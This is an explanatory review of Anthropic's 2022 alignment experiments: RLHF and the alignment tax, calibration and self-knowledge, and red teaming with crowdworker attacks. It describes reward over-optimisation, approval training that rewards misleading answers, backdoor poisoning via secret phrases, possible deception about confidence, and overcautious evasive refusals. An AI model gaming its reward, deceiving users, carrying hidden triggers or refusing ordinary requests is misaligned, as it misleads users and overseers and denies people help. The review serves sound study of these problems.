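# Anthropic's alignment experiments of 2022, before Constitutional AI

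## April 2022: training an assistant on human preferences

Anthropic is an American AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 to work on the safety of AI systems. In early 2022 it had not yet released a product. Between April and November its researchers published four experimental papers: on training an assistant with human preferences (April), on whether a language model can predict which questions it will answer correctly (July), on provoking harmful output in order to reduce it (August), and on how people can supervise a model that has more knowledge than they do (November). Constitutional AI followed in December. In this method, a model's judgements, guided by written principles, replace part of the work that paid people did in the earlier experiments.

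All four papers start from a pretrained language model, a neural network trained on a huge body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Such a model continues text rather than answering people, so it may follow a question with another question. The aim of an assistant that is "helpful, honest, and harmless" comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, which also specifies the model family. The April paper uses models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each model is roughly four times as large as the last.

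OpenAI had just published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, first on answers people wrote and then on people's choices between answers. Its developers mixed pretraining text into the last stage to keep scores on standard tests from falling. The alignment tax is any ability a model loses when it is trained to behave well. A large loss would give developers a reason to skip the training.

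In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set out to build the assistant and measure the alignment tax. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

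### From choices to scores

The preferences came from crowdworkers whom Anthropic paid through the online platforms MTurk and Upwork. They chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model about any task that text can handle. At each of the model's turns, the interface showed two answers, the worker picked one, and the conversation continued from there. In helpfulness conversations, workers picked the more helpful and honest answer. In a separate set, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which later made it hard to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

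The comparisons came in three batches, each from a better model than the last:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, over about five weeks | 22,000 | none |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Context distillation had trained the starting model to behave as if every conversation began with a long prompt of exemplary dialogues. In rejection sampling, this model writes several answers, usually 16, and the worker sees only the one that an early preference model scores highest.

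The team did little quality control. About 20 workers supplied some 80% of the early data, and the team vetted them by reading their side of the conversations, without checking their choices. When the researchers later labelled about 320 pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63%, where chance would give 50%. That is low for data the whole method depends on. Bai and colleagues call it poor compared with similar projects, though they suspect the sample was unlucky. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, presumably because learning from many workers averages out some of their individual noise.

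A preference model is a language model that outputs a single number, the score *r* of an answer. Only differences between scores mean anything. They give the probability that a person will choose answer A over answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_B - r_A}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds. If A leads by 1 point, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, so people should choose A 73% of the time. A lead of 2 points gives 88%. Most of the paper's human comparisons are in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, and 1 point of score equals about 174 Elo points. The probabilities predicted by a preference model trained only on helpfulness data closely matched how often workers chose each response. Its accuracy in picking the winner was more modest. The team's fitted formula gives about 72% for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons. In the same formula,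 doubling the data adds about twice as much accuracy as doubling the parameters.

### Training on the score

The assistant begins as the context-distilled model. It receives a prompt, often a whole conversation up to the user's last message, and writes one answer. The preference model scores the answer, and a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, adjusts the assistant's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. About 137,000 of the prompts came from the crowdworkers' conversations. A large language model wrote another 369,000 after seeing some ten good human examples at a time. Unlike InstructGPT, the assistant was never fine-tuned to imitate human-written answers.

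The quantity it maximises has a second term:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here *r*<sub>PM</sub> is the preference model's score, and the KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities of the trained model π have moved from those of the starting model π₀. The penalty is meant to stop the assistant from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. But Bai and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, keeping the penalty below 0.1 points. By the formula above, a lead of 0.1 points moves the odds from 50% to 52.5%. The researchers concede that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

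### Over-optimisation

Because this constraint is so weak, the results depend heavily on the preference model, which imitates people imperfectly. The 52B version scored a fluent, subtly wrong account of American presidential elections much higher than an answer that admitted ignorance. An assistant trained hard enough against such a model will learn to exploit its mistakes. The result is over-optimisation, in which the score rises while the answers fail to improve or get worse.

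Bai and colleagues tested whether the assistant was overfitting to its preference model without paying for more human judgements. They split their existing comparisons in half, trained one preference model on each half, then trained the assistant against the first model and used the second as a check. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first scored the assistant higher than the second did, by a widening margin. Larger preference models were less prone to this than small ones. Because both halves came from the same workers, the two models probably share some errors, so the gap likely understates the overfitting.

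In the same runs, the score rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, so doubling the gain took four times the divergence. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change δ in the model's output probabilities. The KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, and a smooth function near its minimum grows with the square of the distance, so the divergence is proportional to δ². The score is not expected to start at a minimum or maximum, because the model has not yet been optimised for it, so its gain is proportional to δ and therefore to √KL. They take the straight line as a sign that most of RLHF stays in the region where δ is small, and they conjecture that training there focuses the model on behaviour it already had, without teaching new skills.

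A straight line in the score is no guarantee that people would like the answers better and better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made this precise at OpenAI six months later. They replaced the human judges with a preference model of 6 billion parameters, whose "gold" score counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller preference models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. Assistants then trained against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, eventually about linearly in √KL as in the April paper. The gold score climbed, peaked and fell. Writing *d* for √KL, they fitted it with

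$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for reinforcement learning and rejection sampling respectively, each with its own constants. Setting the slope to zero puts the peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and *d* = α/2β. Under reinforcement learning a larger preference model has a smaller β and the same α, so its peak comes later and higher, which agrees with the April finding that large preference models are more robust. Adding a KL penalty bought nothing in this set-up except an earlier stop, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their settings.

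The judge in these experiments was a model, and its mistakes may differ from people's. Still, other experiments have found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate preference model, when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgments. How the curve depends on the amount of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied that amount but found no explicit law for it.

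Anthropic's own remedy was to keep collecting new data. A preference model is least accurate on very good answers, because its training data contains few of them. So about once a week the team had crowdworkers compare answers from its best assistants, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new preference model and a new assistant from scratch. They deployed several versions at once because RLHF narrows the range of answers a model gives. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant, but it had also been trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore compared two 52B assistants trained with identical settings on helpfulness data only. One used the 44,000 comparisons of the first batch, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Crowdworkers preferred the second, so better data, and not just more of it, made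 the difference. However, a third of the second assistant's data came from rejection sampling, so the control cannot isolate what the weekly RLHF models contributed.

Retraining did not eliminate over-optimisation either. The final preference model still predicted considerably more approval for the new assistants than the crowdworkers gave them. Much of the error arose because the workers' conversations differed from the training prompts.

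### What the training cost

The alignment tax in the April result depended on model size. The team tested its models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading, both zero-shot (the bare question) and few-shot (with worked examples in the prompt). Models below about 10 billion parameters got worse after RLHF, some severely. The 13B and 52B models improved on zero-shot tests and stayed level on few-shot ones, except on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where even they did not gain. Bai and colleagues give "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models. They caution that nearly all the answers the crowdworkers compared came from 52B models, so the small models were learning from material unlike their own output.

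The gains were modest, and RLHF was not always the easiest way to get them. Large models that had already specialised in Python solved more programming problems after RLHF, even though the human feedback contained hardly any code. But prompting the same code models with a few example dialogues, without RLHF, worked slightly better. The models evidently had the skill already, which fits the conjecture that RLHF mainly brings out existing behaviour.

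Crowdworkers also compared the assistant's answers with those of professional writers whom Anthropic had hired to compose ideal dialogues, and preferred the assistant's about 56% of the time. For a version trained only for helpfulness, the figure was 51%. Bai and colleagues cautioned that the writers' prompts included many "softball questions", and said they expected their models to fall well short of a skilled human assistant in real use.

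In November 2022, an outside evaluation by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, compared 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions. Anthropic's 52B model was among the top three for accuracy, for robustness to changes such as typing errors, and for fairness across dialects and groups. It performed about as well as a Microsoft and NVIDIA model ten times its size, except in factual recall, where it scored 22.3% against 34.3% on one test. Liang and colleagues associate that gap with scale, and credit the model's strong overall results to tuning with human feedback. That is plausible, but Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022), in *Language Models are Changing AI*, note that the details of the tuning were not public. The ranking also contains no untuned Anthropic model, so it cannot isolate the effect of tuning or measure the alignment tax.

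Later work has made the "almost-categorical no" hard to defend as a general rule. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and trained it on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. Before training, it averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. Training on refusals with long reasoning reduced harmful answers to 30.8% and accuracy to 56.3%. Training on refusals with a short, fixed line of thought reduced harmful answers to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the model it was built from. Another 32-billion-parameter model lost only about one point on the science test after training on the long-reasoning refusals, and Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because a closely related model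 had written them. Its harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

This training was cruder than Anthropic's because the model only imitated refusals and saw no helpfulness data. The result does not contradict the April measurements, but it shows that size alone does not protect a model. There is also evidence against RLHF itself. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and in which the best remedy, merging models, still left a slight loss. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) reports that weakening the tuning of several model families raised their few-shot scores, where the April paper had found no change, but lost some of their ability to follow instructions.

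Researchers in 2026 are still working to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists remedies such as better safety data and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after it, and proposes a three-stage training process meant to eliminate that drop.

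### Safety work or capabilities work

If preference training makes a model more useful, it is a product improvement as well as a safety measure. Bai and colleagues wrote that aligned models would be "more user-friendly and deployable". This is a drawback for people who fear that AI is advancing too fast.

Paul Christiano, who led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, defended the method in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023). He argues that researchers need to build the basic solution before they can study where it fails, and that more ambitious schemes, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, need the same components. He thinks the early work did little to speed up AI, because imitating good answers works nearly as well commercially and others would soon have developed RLHF anyway. He does not think every advance in RLHF improves safety.

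The comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* focused on ChatGPT, which had come out two months earlier. One commenter saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and estimated its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. A reply credited the free, convenient chat interface and the stronger underlying model, and guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. They disagreed most sharply over whether a model that only imitated good dialogues would have done as well. The April paper cannot settle that, because it compares RLHF with prompting and context distillation but includes no model trained to imitate human-written answers.

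*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, July 2023) divides the problems of RLHF into those that better practice could fix and those that would require a different method. Two features of Anthropic's April data appear among the fixable problems. The regular workers were 68% white, and open-ended conversations would let a malicious worker slip in poisoned examples, for instance by rewarding bad behaviour whenever a secret phrase appears. The fundamental problems concern human judgement. People evaluate difficult work badly even with plenty of time, and a confident wrong answer can win their approval, so training on approval can reward a model for misleading them. Bai and colleagues had found a mild case in their own samples, an etymology of "gaol" with mistakes that most readers would need a reference book to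 catch. They concluded that human feedback stops penalising errors once they become that subtle.

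## July 2022: whether a language model knows what it knows

Subtle errors would do less harm if a model could indicate which of its answers are doubtful. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether Anthropic's models can do this. They treated self-knowledge as a precondition of honesty, because a system cannot report its confidence truthfully without a reasonably accurate estimate. They also wanted to see how honesty generalises, such as from easy questions to hard ones.

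The models had 800 million to 52 billion parameters and the same design as those in the April paper, but were trained on about twice as much text. The team used pretrained models without RLHF in all but one short experiment.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are correct. To measure this, the researchers sorted a model's preferred answers by probability and divided them into ten groups of equal size. In each group they compared the average probability with the share of correct answers. A group with 80% average confidence and 72% correct answers has a gap of 8 points. The expected calibration error is the mean of the ten gaps. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate, for example if it guesses at random among four options and gives each 25% confidence.

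The 52B model was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests when the prompt labeled the options with letters and the model answered with a letter. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included five solved examples. The letters matter because free text splits the probability between different phrasings of a correct answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

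A model answering a multiple-choice question only has to compare the options. To test whether it could judge an option on its own merits, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both dropped considerably. Even the 52B model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples did not fix this. Asking whether a single answer was true or false worked much better. The 52B model was well calibrated on that task except when it gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, where it was overconfident.

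Later work supports the basic finding but not the link between calibration and model size. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each open-ended question and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with under a billion parameters. Perhaps the small models of 2022 struggled with the lettered format as well as the questions.

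Nakkiran and colleagues also propose an explanation. Suppose a model puts 70% on its most likely answer to certain questions but is right only 60% of the time. Moving some of that probability to other answers would improve its predictions of the training text, and pretraining should lead to such an easy improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it has some internal estimate, before it writes the first word, of how its answers will be distributed.

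### P(True): judging an answer

The second step was to have a model judge its own answers. The model answers an open-ended question. A new prompt then repeats the question, presents the answer as a "Proposed Answer" and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics problems (GSM8k), Python programming and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage.

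Without solved examples from the task at hand, P(True) tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the percentages were unreliable. Almost all answers to arithmetic questions, right or wrong, scored above 50%. Solved examples give the model an idea of how often answers to such questions are right, and adding them mainly improved the calibration. They did less for the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every right answer scored 52% and every wrong one 51%, it would be 1 even though the percentages would be poorly calibrated.

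It is also harder for a model to judge its own answers than those of a smaller model, because the smaller model's mistakes are more obvious. A pretrained model has no explicit way to tell its own words from someone else's, but a chat model does, and this introduces a bias. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

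The model was better at judging a proposed answer when the prompt also listed five answers it had sampled. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the model must judge whether "James Monroe" is correct. The list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, so it shows the model a rival answer that it gave more often. Listing the samples helped on all the short-answer tasks but less on programs and written-out mathematics, probably because long solutions are harder to compare.

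Kadavath and colleagues concluded that checking improves faster than answering as models grow, but their results show only that checking improves. Answers with P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference widened with model size. That difference could widen without any improvement in checking. For example, a checker might always accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 5% of all answers are right, 17% of the accepted ones are, a gain of 12 points. If 40% are right, 73% of the accepted ones are, a gain of 33 points. Better evidence that checking improves comes from an experiment in which models of each size judged answers from every other size. Larger models had higher AUROC, even on their own, more sophisticated answers. But the experiment has no common scale for comparing improvement in checking with improvement in answering.

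P(True) became a common baseline for detecting hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false. Its main rival grew out of an idea that Kadavath and colleagues had tried and rejected: sampling many answers and measuring how much they vary. They found that large models often write several different programs that are all correct, so variety need not mean ignorance. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with differences in wording by grouping answers that imply each other and computing the entropy over meanings:

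$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

Here *p*(*c*) is the total probability of all answers with meaning *c*. If a model assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London", the entropy over wordings is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects the model's low uncertainty about the answer.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.698 for P(True) across 30 combinations of models and tasks. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for models larger than those tested, which had at most 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats consistently. Still, P(True) continues to score lower in recent comparisons. For one model on trivia, *Embedding Semantic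 Entropy* (2026) reports 0.670 for P(True) against 0.787.

### P(IK): judging a question

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimated probability that it will answer a question correctly, made before it writes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the network that gives this probability at the end of the question, and fine-tuned the whole model to make the estimates accurate.

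The training labels came from the model's own results. It answered each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". For a predicted probability *p*, the loss on these copies is

$$L(p) = -20\log p - 10\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest where 20/*p* = 10/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 2/3. The model therefore learns to predict its success rate, which is not quite the same as knowledge. Owain Evans, who commented on a draft, gave the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100, where random guessing succeeds about three times in four.

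The team trained one version of the 52B model on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions. Neither version trained on GSM8k.

| Test | AUROC: trivia only | AUROC: four tasks | Brier score: trivia only | Brier score: four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
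| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the model usually answers the question correctly and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The trivia-only model did much worse than 0.25 on LAMBADA because it gave low probabilities to nearly every question. Some ability to rank questions carried over to new tasks, but calibration often did not. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simpler method inspired by P(IK) also did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

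P(IK) changed with information in the prompt. When the 52B model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training had used only bare questions. For GSM8k problems, longer hints generally raised P(IK). Misleading hints raised it less than good ones, and hints from unrelated problems lowered it.

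### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is in general rather than what the particular model knows, just as a good quizmaster can predict which questions most contestants will miss without knowing anything about a particular contestant. The rodeo result does not rule this out, since the article makes the question easier for anyone.

To separate the two explanations, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12B models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Both differences suggest self-knowledge, but they are only about 6 points, and each model's estimates averaged below 50% even on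 the questions that it alone got right. Each model had also been trained on its own results, so it could have learned which topics it was good at without any access to its own knowledge.

The team therefore trained both models on both sets of results. A predicted its own successes with an AUROC of 0.8633, and B predicted A's with 0.8631. B predicted its own successes with 0.8717, and A predicted B's with 0.8460. Averaging over the two sets cancels any difference in the models' general skill at prediction and leaves an advantage of about 0.013 for a model predicting its own successes, which is weak support for the paper's title.

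A similar comparison with larger models found no such advantage. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to predict their own and each other's correctness on exam questions. Qwen, the stronger model, predicted both its own results and Llama's better than Llama did. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models on grammar and word prediction. They compared each model's answers to questions about a sentence with the probabilities it assigned to the words. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random start.

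Other researchers have found signals inside models that predict whether they will answer correctly, though these do not always show self-knowledge. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of models that had read a trivia question but not begun to answer. The classifiers also predicted success on other knowledge tests, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. This supports P(IK), but the difficulty of the questions could still explain much of the result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controlled for difficulty and found that ignoring it makes the signal look about three times as large. On a logic task, some signal still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, but most of it appeared only after the model had started reasoning.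 A repeat with a second version of the model was inconclusive.

The evidence is also divided on whether models can predict their own behaviour, as opposed to their factual accuracy. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its behaviour are more useful to an observer predicting what it will do than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways, but an outside model with the same record of past behaviour predicted this better (a correlation of 0.28, against 0.19 for the models' own predictions). Both results can be right, because an explanation of one decision may carry information that a general forecast lacks.

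Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, measured this ability in commercial models. They asked trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether the model knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's two responses agreed 91% of the time, but mostly because it was usually right and nearly always claimed to know. The reported figures imply that it claimed to know the answers to about 88% of the questions it got wrong, compared with about 77% for GPT 5.2 and 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a scale that corrects for these tendencies, where 0 is chance and 2.5 is nearly perfect, the three models scored between 0.68 and 0.95. Fine-tuning raised the score of a model with only 3 billion parameters from 0.29 to 1.02. It also helped models judge their knowledge of invented facts they had recently learned. Self-assessment can evidently improve with training,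 even if the 2022 experiments found little of it.

### What RLHF does to calibration

The one experiment of 2022 on models trained with RLHF found them badly miscalibrated. Because RLHF narrows the range of a model's answers, one that scores only somewhat better than its rivals can end up with nearly all the probability. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired this by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities, from 1 to 2.5. If a model gives two options 95% and 5%, the odds are 19 to 1, and a temperature of 2.5 raises them to the power 1/2.5:

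$$19^{1/2.5} \approx 3.25, \qquad \frac{3.25}{1 + 3.25} \approx 0.76$$

The 95% becomes about 76%. The same temperature worked on three tests, which suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence fairly evenly without destroying the information in it. The researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found the same pattern in a much stronger model. On a set of exam questions, the pretrained GPT-4 was "highly calibrated", but later training significantly reduced its calibration. But finished products could retain some calibration. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar confidence.

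Nakkiran and colleagues traced the loss of calibration to the kind of training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate good answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version then trained on preferences was significantly overconfident. Imitation training keeps the pretraining objective, which penalises misplaced confidence, while preference training drops it. Step-by-step reasoning separately harms calibration, because the model cannot predict its answer before working it out. Chat models that reasoned this way were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems, so a single temperature setting could hardly correct both. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that even frontier models largely fail to express their uncertainty faithfully.

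Good calibration does not prevent hallucination either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a calibrated pretrained model must make some errors. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid this by saying "I don't know", but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for that, so guessing always pays. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A correct answer earns 1 point, so answering with confidence *p* has the expected score

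$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

Such scoring still needs someone who knows the right answers. Kadavath and colleagues noted that pretraining imitates human writing, so their experiments could not distinguish what is true from what people say. The difference will matter most when a model knows something that people do not. The researchers also left open the possibility that a model would learn to deceive, and its reported confidence could then be false even if its internal estimate were accurate.

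## August 2022: red teaming, and the conflict between helpful and harmless

Anthropic used red teaming to look for failures such as helping someone commit a crime. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output in order to find and reduce it. The April and August papers share the resulting harmlessness data, for which crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two answers at each turn, which let them see how badly the model could behave. As a result, these conversations got steadily worse, unlike the helpfulness conversations, which steadily improved.

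### Two goals in one preference model

In training, the answer that the worker had not chosen counted as the better one. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. A preference model trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other, which means it systematically scored the wrong answer higher. This is probably because the answer that best satisfies a harmful request is usually also the more harmful one. A preference model trained only on harmlessness data learns to favour answers that do little to help.

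Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, and larger models coped better. The team also varied the weight λ given to errors on the harmlessness data:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model first classifies the request and then applies the matching standard, and that larger models are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones.

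Earlier in the project, many of the assistants trained on these scores gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range found in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise. Refusing is easy to learn, because the model only has to recognise a harmful request and say that it can't answer. A better reply would explain the objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, and the team called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator". But the workers had always steered the conversation towards the worse answer, so the data contained no examples of good replies to harmful requests after the first turn.

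Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RLHF partly fixed the evasiveness. Bai and colleagues recommended that future workers choose the best answer instead of the worst, although in early trials some workers got confused when they had to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful reply.

The team also tried a detector that measures how far a request lies from helpful requests in the model's internal activity. It distinguished harmful requests from helpful ones with an AUROC of about 0.85 without seeing any harmful examples, and 0.94 after seeing ten.

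### The August experiment

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (August 2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues studied which models are hardest to attack. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks. Before each attack, the worker wrote a short description of the plan. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and at the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers were assigned to models at random and did not know which one they were talking to.

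There were four types of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters):

| Type | Safety measure | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None; one example conversation in the prompt | 5,152 |
| Prompted | 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 answers and the worker sees the two that a preference model scores as least harmful | 3,981 |
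| RLHF | Training to maximise the preference model's score | 7,871 |

The prompted models received the most attacks because 17,739 attacks on the 52B version supplied the comparisons for training the preference model. That model also provided a second measure of success by scoring each of the assistant's answers. The lowest score in a conversation represented the worst thing the assistant had said.

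By this score, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed little change with size. No method eliminated harmful answers. Rejection sampling was the safest at any size, although the 52B RLHF model matched it on the score. Ganguli and colleagues believe that rejection sampling did so well because its answers tended to be evasive. Prompting had made earlier models less toxic on a fixed set of test prompts, but it did little better than no safety measure against people who could adapt their attacks.

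The finding about RLHF, which comes first in the paper's abstract, depends on the measure used. The attackers' own ratings show no clear trend with size for any model type. The trend appears only in the preference model's score, which the RLHF models had been trained to maximise, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. The over-optimisation experiments showed that such a score can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. Each RLHF model had also been trained against a preference model of its own size, so the trend cannot separate the effect of a larger assistant from that of a better preference model. Attacks that workers rated as more successful tended to get worse scores, but the scores varied widely among attacks with the same rating.

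The ratings are noisy too, so the absence of a trend in them is not proof that size made no difference. To measure the noise, the team had three other workers judge each of 1,000 attacks, half on the 52B prompted model and half on the 52B RLHF model. Fleiss's kappa compares the observed agreement between raters, *P*<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, *P*<sub>e</sub>:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

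Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks. If 35% of ratings are "yes", two random ratings agree 54.5% of the time, and a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters agree about 77% of the time and disagree on whether the attack worked in nearly one case in four.

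### Who attacked, and what they missed

About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some were much better at it than others. If the best attackers had happened to get certain models, those models would look less safe than they were. Ganguli and colleagues checked for this with a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each worker a separate baseline:

$$y = \beta_{\text{size, type}} + u_{\text{worker}} + \gamma \, h_{\text{plan}} + \delta \, m_{\text{platform}} + \varepsilon$$

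Here *y* is either measure of success, *u* is the worker's general skill, *h* is the preference model's score for the worker's written plan, and *m* marks which of the two crowdwork platforms the worker used. The main results still held with this check, which adjusts for an uneven distribution of attackers between models. It cannot correct a biased measure or account for kinds of attack that nobody tried.

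The dataset lacks several kinds of attack, including some that succeeded when the researchers tried them informally. No worker asked for malicious programs, although the models had trained partly on computer code. Some workers, whose pay depended on how many conversations they finished, used a template to produce many near-identical attacks.

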